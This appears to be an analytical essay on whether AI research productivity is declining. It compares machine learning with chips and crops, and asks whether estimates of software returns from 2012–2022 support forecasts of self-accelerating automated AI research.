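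### Fewer ideas or weaker experiments?

Weak experiments can hide a decline in research productivity, because they make later work look more successful than it was. They can also cause a decline. If researchers can't tell which of two methods is better, they may abandon good ideas and spend years refining bad ones, even when plenty of good ideas remain.

The best evidence of slower discovery comes from optimisers. Schmidt and colleagues compared methods under equal conditions and found that six years of work on dozens of alternatives had not produced a consistent improvement on Adam. Some later methods, such as Muon, do seem to be better, so there were still better ideas to find.

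In metric learning, careless comparisons exaggerated the gains from new training formulas. A fair comparison then found little progress, though this may be because the network or the datasets limited all the methods to about the same accuracy.

The ResNet-50 result points to weak training practice more than to a shortage of ideas. Wightman and colleagues mostly combined published techniques, and their accuracy was almost a full point higher than in earlier attempts. This easy improvement had been available for years, but researchers put more effort into new designs.

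Crowding lowers progress per researcher even if good ideas are no harder to find. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that researchers in the same specialised area often work on the same problem without knowing it. Since they rarely publish failures, others spend time and compute on ideas that somebody has already ruled out.

### Larger teams and longer reference lists

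If researchers need to know more before they can contribute, they may specialise and work in larger teams. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (Harrison, 2024) looked for signs of this in 5,186 papers published between 1983 and 2023 in 12 long-running AI journals and conferences. The average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose, and they rose faster in a separate sample of 1,422 prominent papers posted online since 2012.

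The trends fit a growing burden of knowledge, but other causes could produce them. A commenter on the post suggested that students now have to publish more papers and collaborate to do so. Reference lists may also grow simply because there are more papers to cite. Harrison agreed that the original wording had been too strong and called the result a weak addition to evidence from other fields. The AI samples included everyone, so the habits of senior researchers could affect the figures. Studies of mathematics and economics had avoided this by looking only at people publishing for the first time.

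### Comparison with chips and crops

Research productivity has fallen in many other fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured it by dividing the percentage growth of a technology by the effective number of researchers working on it. The figures for crops are ranges because the paper counted research in two ways.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Halving time |
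|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (Besiroglu) | To 2020 at the latest | −4% to −26% | 17 to 2.3 years |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 years |
| Maize | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 11 to 7 years |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 16 to 9 years |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 21 to 11 years |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | None, or 21 years |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 years |

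The low end of Besiroglu's range is similar to the slower declines in crop research, while the high end is faster than any decline in Bloom and colleagues' summary. But research productivity can fall quickly even if ideas aren't running out quickly. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 per cent a year while research effort rose 18-fold, so growth per researcher fell 18-fold. Yet relative to how much the technology improved, chips had the smallest decline of all the cases with comparable figures. Better chips were worth the extra research, so companies kept expanding it, and this expansion made research productivity fall quickly.

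The same arithmetic applies to AI. If progress continues at a steady rate, research productivity falls as fast as research input grows. Productivity would fall by 25 per cent a year if input grew like NeurIPS attendance from 2012 to 2019, and by 5 per cent a year if it grew like submissions to CVPR from 2005 to 2014. The choice of input measure alone can therefore produce almost all of Besiroglu's range.

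Counting only some of a field's research can exaggerate the fall in productivity. In 1971 Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the chip industry's research. Dividing the growth in chip density by Intel's research alone gives a 347-fold fall in productivity instead of an 18-fold one. Counting only deep learning researchers after 2012 has the same effect.

The figures also cover different periods. Those for chips and crops span about four decades, whereas those for deep learning start soon after a new approach arrived. In the earlier example of a reset, research productivity drops by a third in the first year but by only a tenth in the eighth. A steep early decline in AI would therefore be weak evidence about the rate of decline over the following decades.

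### Is growth per researcher the right measure?

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that improves a technology by a constant percentage, and they admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. Critics object that part of the result follows from this definition, since maize research looks less productive when gains are measured in percentages than when they are measured in bushels.

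In image classification, by contrast, counting the errors avoided would make the decline in research productivity look much steeper than percentage reductions would. The ImageNet winner of 2014 made 50 fewer errors per 1,000 pictures than the winner of 2013, while the winner of 2017 made about 7 fewer than the winner of 2016.

Another objection is that growth depends on more than ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example that if farmers don't buy better seeds, yields stagnate even though the research succeeded. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, compared American firms' patents with their research spending and found that patents per unit of research input had risen. According to Asterisk, the average firm's ratio was up 50 per cent since 1977, though the figures vary too much to be sure of the increase. The number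 of breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled, counting as breakthroughs those whose text is unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones.

This objection is weaker for AI benchmarks, because a technique can raise a score even if nobody buys it. But scores also rise with training compute, which grew quickly after 2012, so the productivity of the researchers' own ideas may have fallen faster than it appears from benchmark scores.

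Research productivity could also fall on each benchmark while overall progress stays steady, if researchers keep opening new areas. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, which rises when scores improve and when researchers introduce new tests. The index doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years, and a simple formula that assumes constant productivity roughly fits it. Recent growth was faster than the formula predicts, perhaps because AI research was getting a larger share of the world's computing.

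But Douglas and Verstyuk measure productivity differently from Bloom and colleagues. They relate the level of the index to the number of researchers and the amount of compute, while Bloom and colleagues relate its growth rate to the number of researchers. If the index keeps growing by 26 to 32 per cent a year while the field hires more people, growth per researcher still falls. The index is therefore evidence against a slowdown in AI as a whole, but not against a decline in research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it.

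### When did the decline begin?

Research productivity in image classification began to fall within about five years of AlexNet. The yearly fall in the error rate roughly halved after 2015, from 40 to 21 per cent, while submissions to CVPR rose by 19 per cent between 2014 and 2016. Progress per submission therefore fell by more than half. Progress per NeurIPS attendee fell by about three-quarters, because attendance doubled in those two years. The limits of the ImageNet test may explain part of the decline. But even if the error rate had kept falling by 40 per cent a year, progress per submission would have dropped by 16 per cent.

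Research productivity rose sharply in 2012 and then fell. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in two categories of cancer research, where productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then declined. They suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find before they get harder.

Work on optimisers seems to have reached diminishing returns even sooner, since Adam appeared only two years after AlexNet and was still hard to beat in 2020.

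In speech recognition, the best error rate on telephone calls fell by about 16 per cent a year from 2011 to 2015 and by 20 per cent a year from 2015 to 2017. Research productivity fell only if research input rose by more than about a quarter between the two periods. Input probably did rise that much, given how many people companies were hiring, but the conference figures don't count speech researchers separately.

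BLEU scores for machine translation rose more slowly after 2016, but BLEU is too unreliable for this to be good evidence that research productivity fell.

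## Do returns measured after 2012 hold for other periods?

Returns measured after 2012 are probably too high for periods without a new approach. The usual estimate of these returns, *r*, for image recognition is 1.44, and it comes from a decade that began with the switch to deep learning. If that switch was an 18-fold reset, the same data would fit a true *r* of about 1, the value above which automated AI research could keep speeding itself up. The estimate for a chess program, where the data are much better, is 0.83.

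### The estimate for image recognition

Erdil and colleagues had one figure for progress from 2012 to 2022, the nine-month doubling time for algorithms. For research input, they counted everyone with a paper that the OpenAlex database labels as both computer vision and deep learning. Their naive estimate of *r* was 1.45. In natural logarithms, the growth rates behind it are

$$g_A = \frac{\ln 2}{0.75} = 0.92, \qquad g_I = \frac{0.92}{1.45} = 0.64$$

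A rate of 0.64 means that the number of authors grew by 89 per cent a year, or nearly 600-fold in ten years.

They also made a Bayesian estimate, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. The starting range for *r* was wide, with 90 per cent of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5. The single growth figure narrowed this to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44. It did little to narrow the two exponents individually, since λ could still be anywhere from 0.3 to 6.

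The true uncertainty is larger because the nine-month figure could be anywhere from 4 to 25 months, which would put the naive estimate between 0.5 and 3.3.

The count of authors matters just as much, because it includes people already in the field who switched to deep learning. Suppose the number of vision researchers grew by 20 per cent a year, about as fast as submissions to CVPR from 2014 to 2025, while the share using deep learning rose from 1 to 90 per cent. The number of deep learning authors would then grow by 88 per cent a year, almost exactly the rate in the data. Counting all vision researchers instead would give an *r* of 0.92 / 0.18, or 5.1. If their number grew by 40 per cent a year, *r* would be 2.7.

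The narrow count makes more sense here than it did for explaining why the whole field sped up, because the nine-month figure covers only neural networks. Somebody refining support vector machines in 2013 did nothing to make neural networks more efficient. But the narrow count leaves out people in other fields whose ideas helped, such as the translation researchers behind the transformer. Ho and Whitfill, who made similar estimates for Epoch AI, describe the same problem in counting researchers for language models, which use residual connections from computer vision. They think a broader count would probably grow more slowly and so raise *r*.

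### Why an *r* of 1 matters

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes a scenario in which AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling is harder to achieve, and *r* determines which effect is stronger.

In Eth and Davidson's version, each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes $2^{1/r}/2$ times as long.

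| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer |
| 0.83 (chess program) | 15% longer |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.44 (image recognition) | 19% shorter |
| 3 | 37% shorter |

If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 1.44, the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings in just over five months. The formula must stop holding before then, and Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software approaches physical limits. Progress can also be fast for a while when *r* is below 1. They estimate roughly a 30-fold improvement in the first year if *r* is 0.7.

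The threshold for *r* is lower than 1 if the economy also invests its extra output in more research equipment. In a simple model by Erdil and colleagues, growth accelerates if *r* plus the exponent on capital in the economy's production function is above 1. With an exponent of one-third, *r* would only need to be above two-thirds.

Acceleration is also harder if only humans can do some research tasks, as in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). In its model, research capacity grows in the long run at either the growth rate of effective compute or the rate at which the bottleneck from human-only tasks eases as their share shrinks, whichever is slower. Returns to research could therefore be high without causing an acceleration if a few tasks remained hard to automate.

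The estimate for image recognition also measures the compute needed to train a network, while the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the compute needed to run them. Eth and Davidson reply that training and running networks have become more efficient at similar rates. The compute needed to run image networks halved every 15 months from 2012 to 2017, close to the 16 months for training.

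### How much a reset could inflate *r*

How much a reset at the start of the data inflates *r* depends on its size. Suppose λ is 1, research input grows at a steady rate $g_I$, and technology was growing at *r* times that rate before a reset of size *c*. Solving the idea production function for the next *T* years gives

$$\ln\frac{A_T}{A_0} = r\,\ln\!\left[1 + c^{1/r}\left(e^{g_I T}-1\right)\right]$$

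For image recognition, *T* is 10 and the left side is 9.24. The table shows the true *r* that would produce this much progress after resets of different sizes. The first column of results uses the count of deep learning authors, and the second uses the hypothetical count of all vision researchers.

| Size of reset | Input grows 89% a year | Input grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 5.1 |
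| 10-fold | 1.09 | 4.0 |
| 18-fold | 1.00 | 3.7 |
| 100-fold | 0.73 | 2.8 |

A moderate reset brings *r* down to the threshold with the narrow count of researchers, but with the broad count *r* stays well above 1 even after a 100-fold reset. At least within these ranges, the choice of which researchers to count therefore matters more than the size of the reset.

Nobody has measured the size of the 2012 reset. A single average growth rate can't show it, because ten years of steady progress can have the same average as a fast start followed by a slowdown. Ho and Whitfill also assume that software progressed at a constant rate, and they call the evidence for this "quite weak".

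Fields that did not switch to deep learning offer a rough comparison. The table gives Erdil and colleagues' estimates for image recognition and five other cases.

| Field | Period | Naive estimate | Fitted *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
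| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish (chess) | 2013–2024 | 2.4 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| US economy | 1948–2014 | 0.27 | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |

(The ranges cover 90 per cent of the probability. The figures for the US economy exclude results in which more research slowed progress.)

Logic solvers and linear programming have fitted values of *r* above 1 over two decades, so a value like 1.44 does not by itself indicate a reset. But the figure for logic solvers is especially weak, because Erdil and colleagues got its doubling time of two years by combining Moore's law with Fichte and colleagues' conclusion that software had mattered at least as much as hardware.

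### A switch to neural networks in the middle of the data

Stockfish is an open-source chess program. In 2020 its developers began using a small neural network to judge positions, and its efficiency jumped. Unlike the data for image recognition, the Stockfish data cover seven years before the switch to neural networks as well as several years after it.

The data are also much more detailed. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of playing strength, and they measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes. They converted gains in strength into gains in efficiency by estimating how much extra computing time would have produced the same improvement. A rise of about 99 points in Elo, the usual chess rating, corresponded to a doubling of efficiency.

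Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so the naive estimate of *r*, the ratio of the two, is 2.4. The fitted exponents are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, which give an *r* of 0.83. At that value, 23 per cent growth in testing can sustain only 19 per cent growth in efficiency. In the fitted model, the rest of the growth was temporary and came from the many easy improvements still available in 2013 and from jumps such as the one in 2020.

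The model allows for such jumps by drawing progress from a distribution in which most gains are small and a few are enormous. To test it, Erdil and colleagues fitted it to the first 80 per cent of the data and checked it on the rest. They chose a cut-off after the 2020 jump because a model fitted without the jump would have given large gains a very low probability. Progress before 2020 was therefore a poor guide to how large a gain a new approach could bring.

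The model treats the jump as a lucky discovery, after which further ideas are harder to find, whereas a reset would make them easier to find. If the neural network gave Stockfish's developers many new things to try, progress after 2020 would have been faster than the model predicts. The fit would then underestimate β and overestimate *r*, so the true *r* could be below 0.83. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

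Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight than image recognition because the Stockfish data are better. Eth and Davidson give it less, partly because they say the chess algorithms don't depend on deep learning, which was true only until 2020. Chess is a narrow problem, and the estimated *r* of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1. But Stockfish shows how wrong the naive method can be when a project is young and a new approach arrives during the period measured.

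### How much deep learning research depends on compute

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson estimated how research output depends on compute and on researchers. They measured each new vision model's gain in log-odds over the models that other papers used as a baseline. They also estimated how much compute each model had used.

The researchers' input was harder to measure, since five experts contribute more than five beginners. The study trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal from its authors' records. The network had to summarise each team in a single number, which the study used as the team's research input. This number explained more than 55 per cent of the variation in citations and journal standing, four to five times as much as common measures such as the number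 of earlier papers.

| Models | Exponent on compute | Exponent on researchers | Implied compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (96) | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 29% to 31% |
| Object detection (40) | 0.25 | 0.32 to 0.35 | 41% to 44% |
| Both together (136) | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.28 to 0.30 | 34% to 37% |

In the combined estimates, doubling a project's compute raises the rate of progress by 11 to 13 per cent, and doubling its researchers raises it by 21 to 23 per cent. The last column gives the share of its budget that a cost-conscious laboratory would spend on compute. In most other fields of American science and engineering, equipment accounts for between 3 and 20 per cent of the budget.

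These estimates compare teams working in the same year, so they don't show what would happen if the whole field doubled in size. They also measure compute by how much each model used. A larger training run improves a model even without new ideas, so part of the exponent on compute may reflect scale alone.

Automated research is less likely to accelerate if it depends on compute, because with a fixed stock of chips only the number of AI researchers can grow. Ho and Whitfill show that if researchers and compute combine in the Cobb–Douglas form, research accelerates only when *r* multiplied by the non-compute share of research input exceeds 1. With the vision estimate of 1.44 for *r*, the product is 1.02 if compute's share is 29 per cent and 0.81 if it is 44 per cent.

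For leading AI companies, Ho and Whitfill put the compute share at about two-thirds, which would cut *r* from 1.44 to 0.48. They say this correction brings all their estimates below 1, including those for language models. In a separate calculation for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, they used growth rates, in natural logarithms, of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. These give an *r* of about 0.96 before the correction and 0.32 after it. If compute and researchers are strong complements, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's two results, the feedback would fail at any value of *r*.

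### Did 2012 change the exponents?

A change in the exponents would have a more lasting effect than a reset, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* shows how large it could be. Let *a* be the exponent on compute or other capital, *b* the exponent on researchers, φ the exponent on existing knowledge, and *n* the growth rate of the workforce. Long-run technological growth is then

$$g = \frac{a+b}{1-a-\varphi}\,n$$

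With *b* at 0.4 and φ at 0.5, values the paper takes from earlier research, raising *a* from 0.05 to 0.2 doubles long-run growth from *n* to 2*n*. The higher exponent makes it worth buying more equipment. Better equipment speeds up research and therefore economic growth, which pays for still more equipment.

The exponent on compute probably rose around 2012. Deep learning research depends more on equipment than most other sciences do, and the training compute of notable systems began to grow much faster around 2010, which fits with extra compute having become more useful. But the paper's data start in 2012, so the paper compares deep learning with other sciences rather than with earlier research on image recognition. Researchers could also have used more compute simply because GPUs were cheap.

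There is much less evidence that β fell. A lower β would have kept progress fast, but progress in image recognition slowed after 2015, which fits a reset better. Steady progress in speech recognition could reflect a lower β or more researchers.

A direct test would need separate estimates of λ and β for the years before and after 2012. These are hard to get because technology and research input usually grow together. In the data for the US economy, their correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data are only about as useful for separating the exponents as three independent observations. Even the effect of research input on productivity was not statistically significant. The exponents are even harder to separate in the vision data, which give only one average growth rate for the whole decade.

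### Should estimates of *r* include resets?

Eth and Davidson come closest to including resets, because they count new paradigms such as deep learning as software progress. They apply the vision estimate from 2012 to 2022 to future automated research. They then raise that estimate, perhaps by up to a factor of two for improvements after training and by another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Their best guess for *r* is about 1 to 4.

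New approaches keep arriving, which is a reason to include them in the estimate. Neural translation and the transformer followed within five years of AlexNet, and Ho and Whitfill suggest that reasoning models may have sped up algorithmic progress again. An estimate that removed every such advance would not describe research as people actually do it. In Olsson's model, a larger workforce finds new paradigms more often, which implies that automated researchers would also produce resets.

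Two papers from 2026 give reasons for caution, although neither is specifically about 2012. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that researchers can find each idea only once. AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and balancing model size and data better. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models a supply of research opportunities that get harder to exploit as AI becomes more capable. Self-improvement takes off in this model when the gain from AI's own contribution exceeds the increase in difficulty at that point, so current returns matter more than the average over the decade that followed the 2012 reset.

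Even if resets recur, the period from 2012 to 2022 gives the first one too much weight, because it includes the whole gain from the switch to deep learning but none of the years researchers spent refining the older methods. An 18-fold reset adds 0.29 a year to the logarithmic growth rate when spread over 10 years, but only 0.10 when spread over 30. A fair estimate would cover at least one full cycle, from one change of approach to the next. The estimated *r* can be low even over a period that includes resets. The US economy went through many changes of technology between 1948 and 2014, and its estimated *r* is only about 0.25.

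It makes sense to include resets at their long-run frequency in a forecast that covers several decades of growing compute. A forecast of automated research on fixed hardware is different, because extra researchers may not be enough to cause the next reset. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, and suggests that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. The 2012 change fits this explanation, since it depended partly on GPUs. Until someone shows that research effort alone can produce such changes, a fixed-hardware forecast should leave the 2012 reset out of *r* and give the possibility of another one its own probability.
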